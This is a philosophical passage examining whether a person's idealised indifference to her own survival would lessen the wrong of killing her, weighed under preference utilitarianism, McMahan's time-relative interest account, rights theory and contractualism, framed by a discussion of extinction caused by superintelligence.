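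Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, finds that nearly everyone agrees extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early deaths. This includes most people who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, many of whom explicitly forbid methods that cut lives short. Whether the woman's idealised indifference would weaken the objection to killing her depends on why killing is wrong.

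Preference utilitarians object to killing because it frustrates preferences. If they count actual preferences, the woman's wish to live counts in full. John Harsanyi instead counted the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. If she would be indifferent under those conditions, killing her would frustrate none of her preferences that count, though it might frustrate her sister's. The argument works best on this theory. But Harsanyi's conditions do not include centuries of moral reflection, and the earlier accounts of full information gave little reason to expect her to be indifferent without such reflection.

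In *The Ethics of Killing*, Jeff McMahan bases the harm of death on a person's time-relative interest in continuing to live. The strength of this interest depends on how much good her future contains and how closely she is connected with the later self who would enjoy it. If the woman's forty years contain 80 units of good and she is on average three-quarters connected with her later selves, her present interest is 80 × 0.75 = 60. What she would think after ten thousand years of reflection does not affect this result unless idealised preferences also determine what is good for her. McMahan also holds that killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect her, so it does not become less wrong when she has less to lose.

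Rights protect a person however much or little she would lose. If a man owns an old coat that he wouldn't miss if he thought about it properly, a stranger who takes it without asking still steals it. The man can give up his right to the coat by agreeing to part with it, but he hasn't agreed just because he would if he were wiser. Some philosophers base the right to life on an idealised desire to live, which lets them say that a suicidal teenager still has the right. They would have to say that a woman whose idealised self was indifferent to survival might lack it, unless they idealised her desires only slightly.

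Torres also cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's account of extinction under contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle allowing extinction if it harms their interests without their agreement. The woman could reject a principle that allowed others to kill her because of a prediction about her. So could the 70 indifferent people in the CEV example, since they also want to live now.

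Rights do not settle whom others should save when they cannot save everybody. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who want it, each of whom would live another forty years with it. A reliable prediction shows that, after long reflection, one would be indifferent to her own survival and the other would not. If idealised preferences determine how bad death is for each patient, the doctor has a reason to give the dose to the one who would still care about surviving. But it is hard to believe that the doctor should consider the prediction at all.
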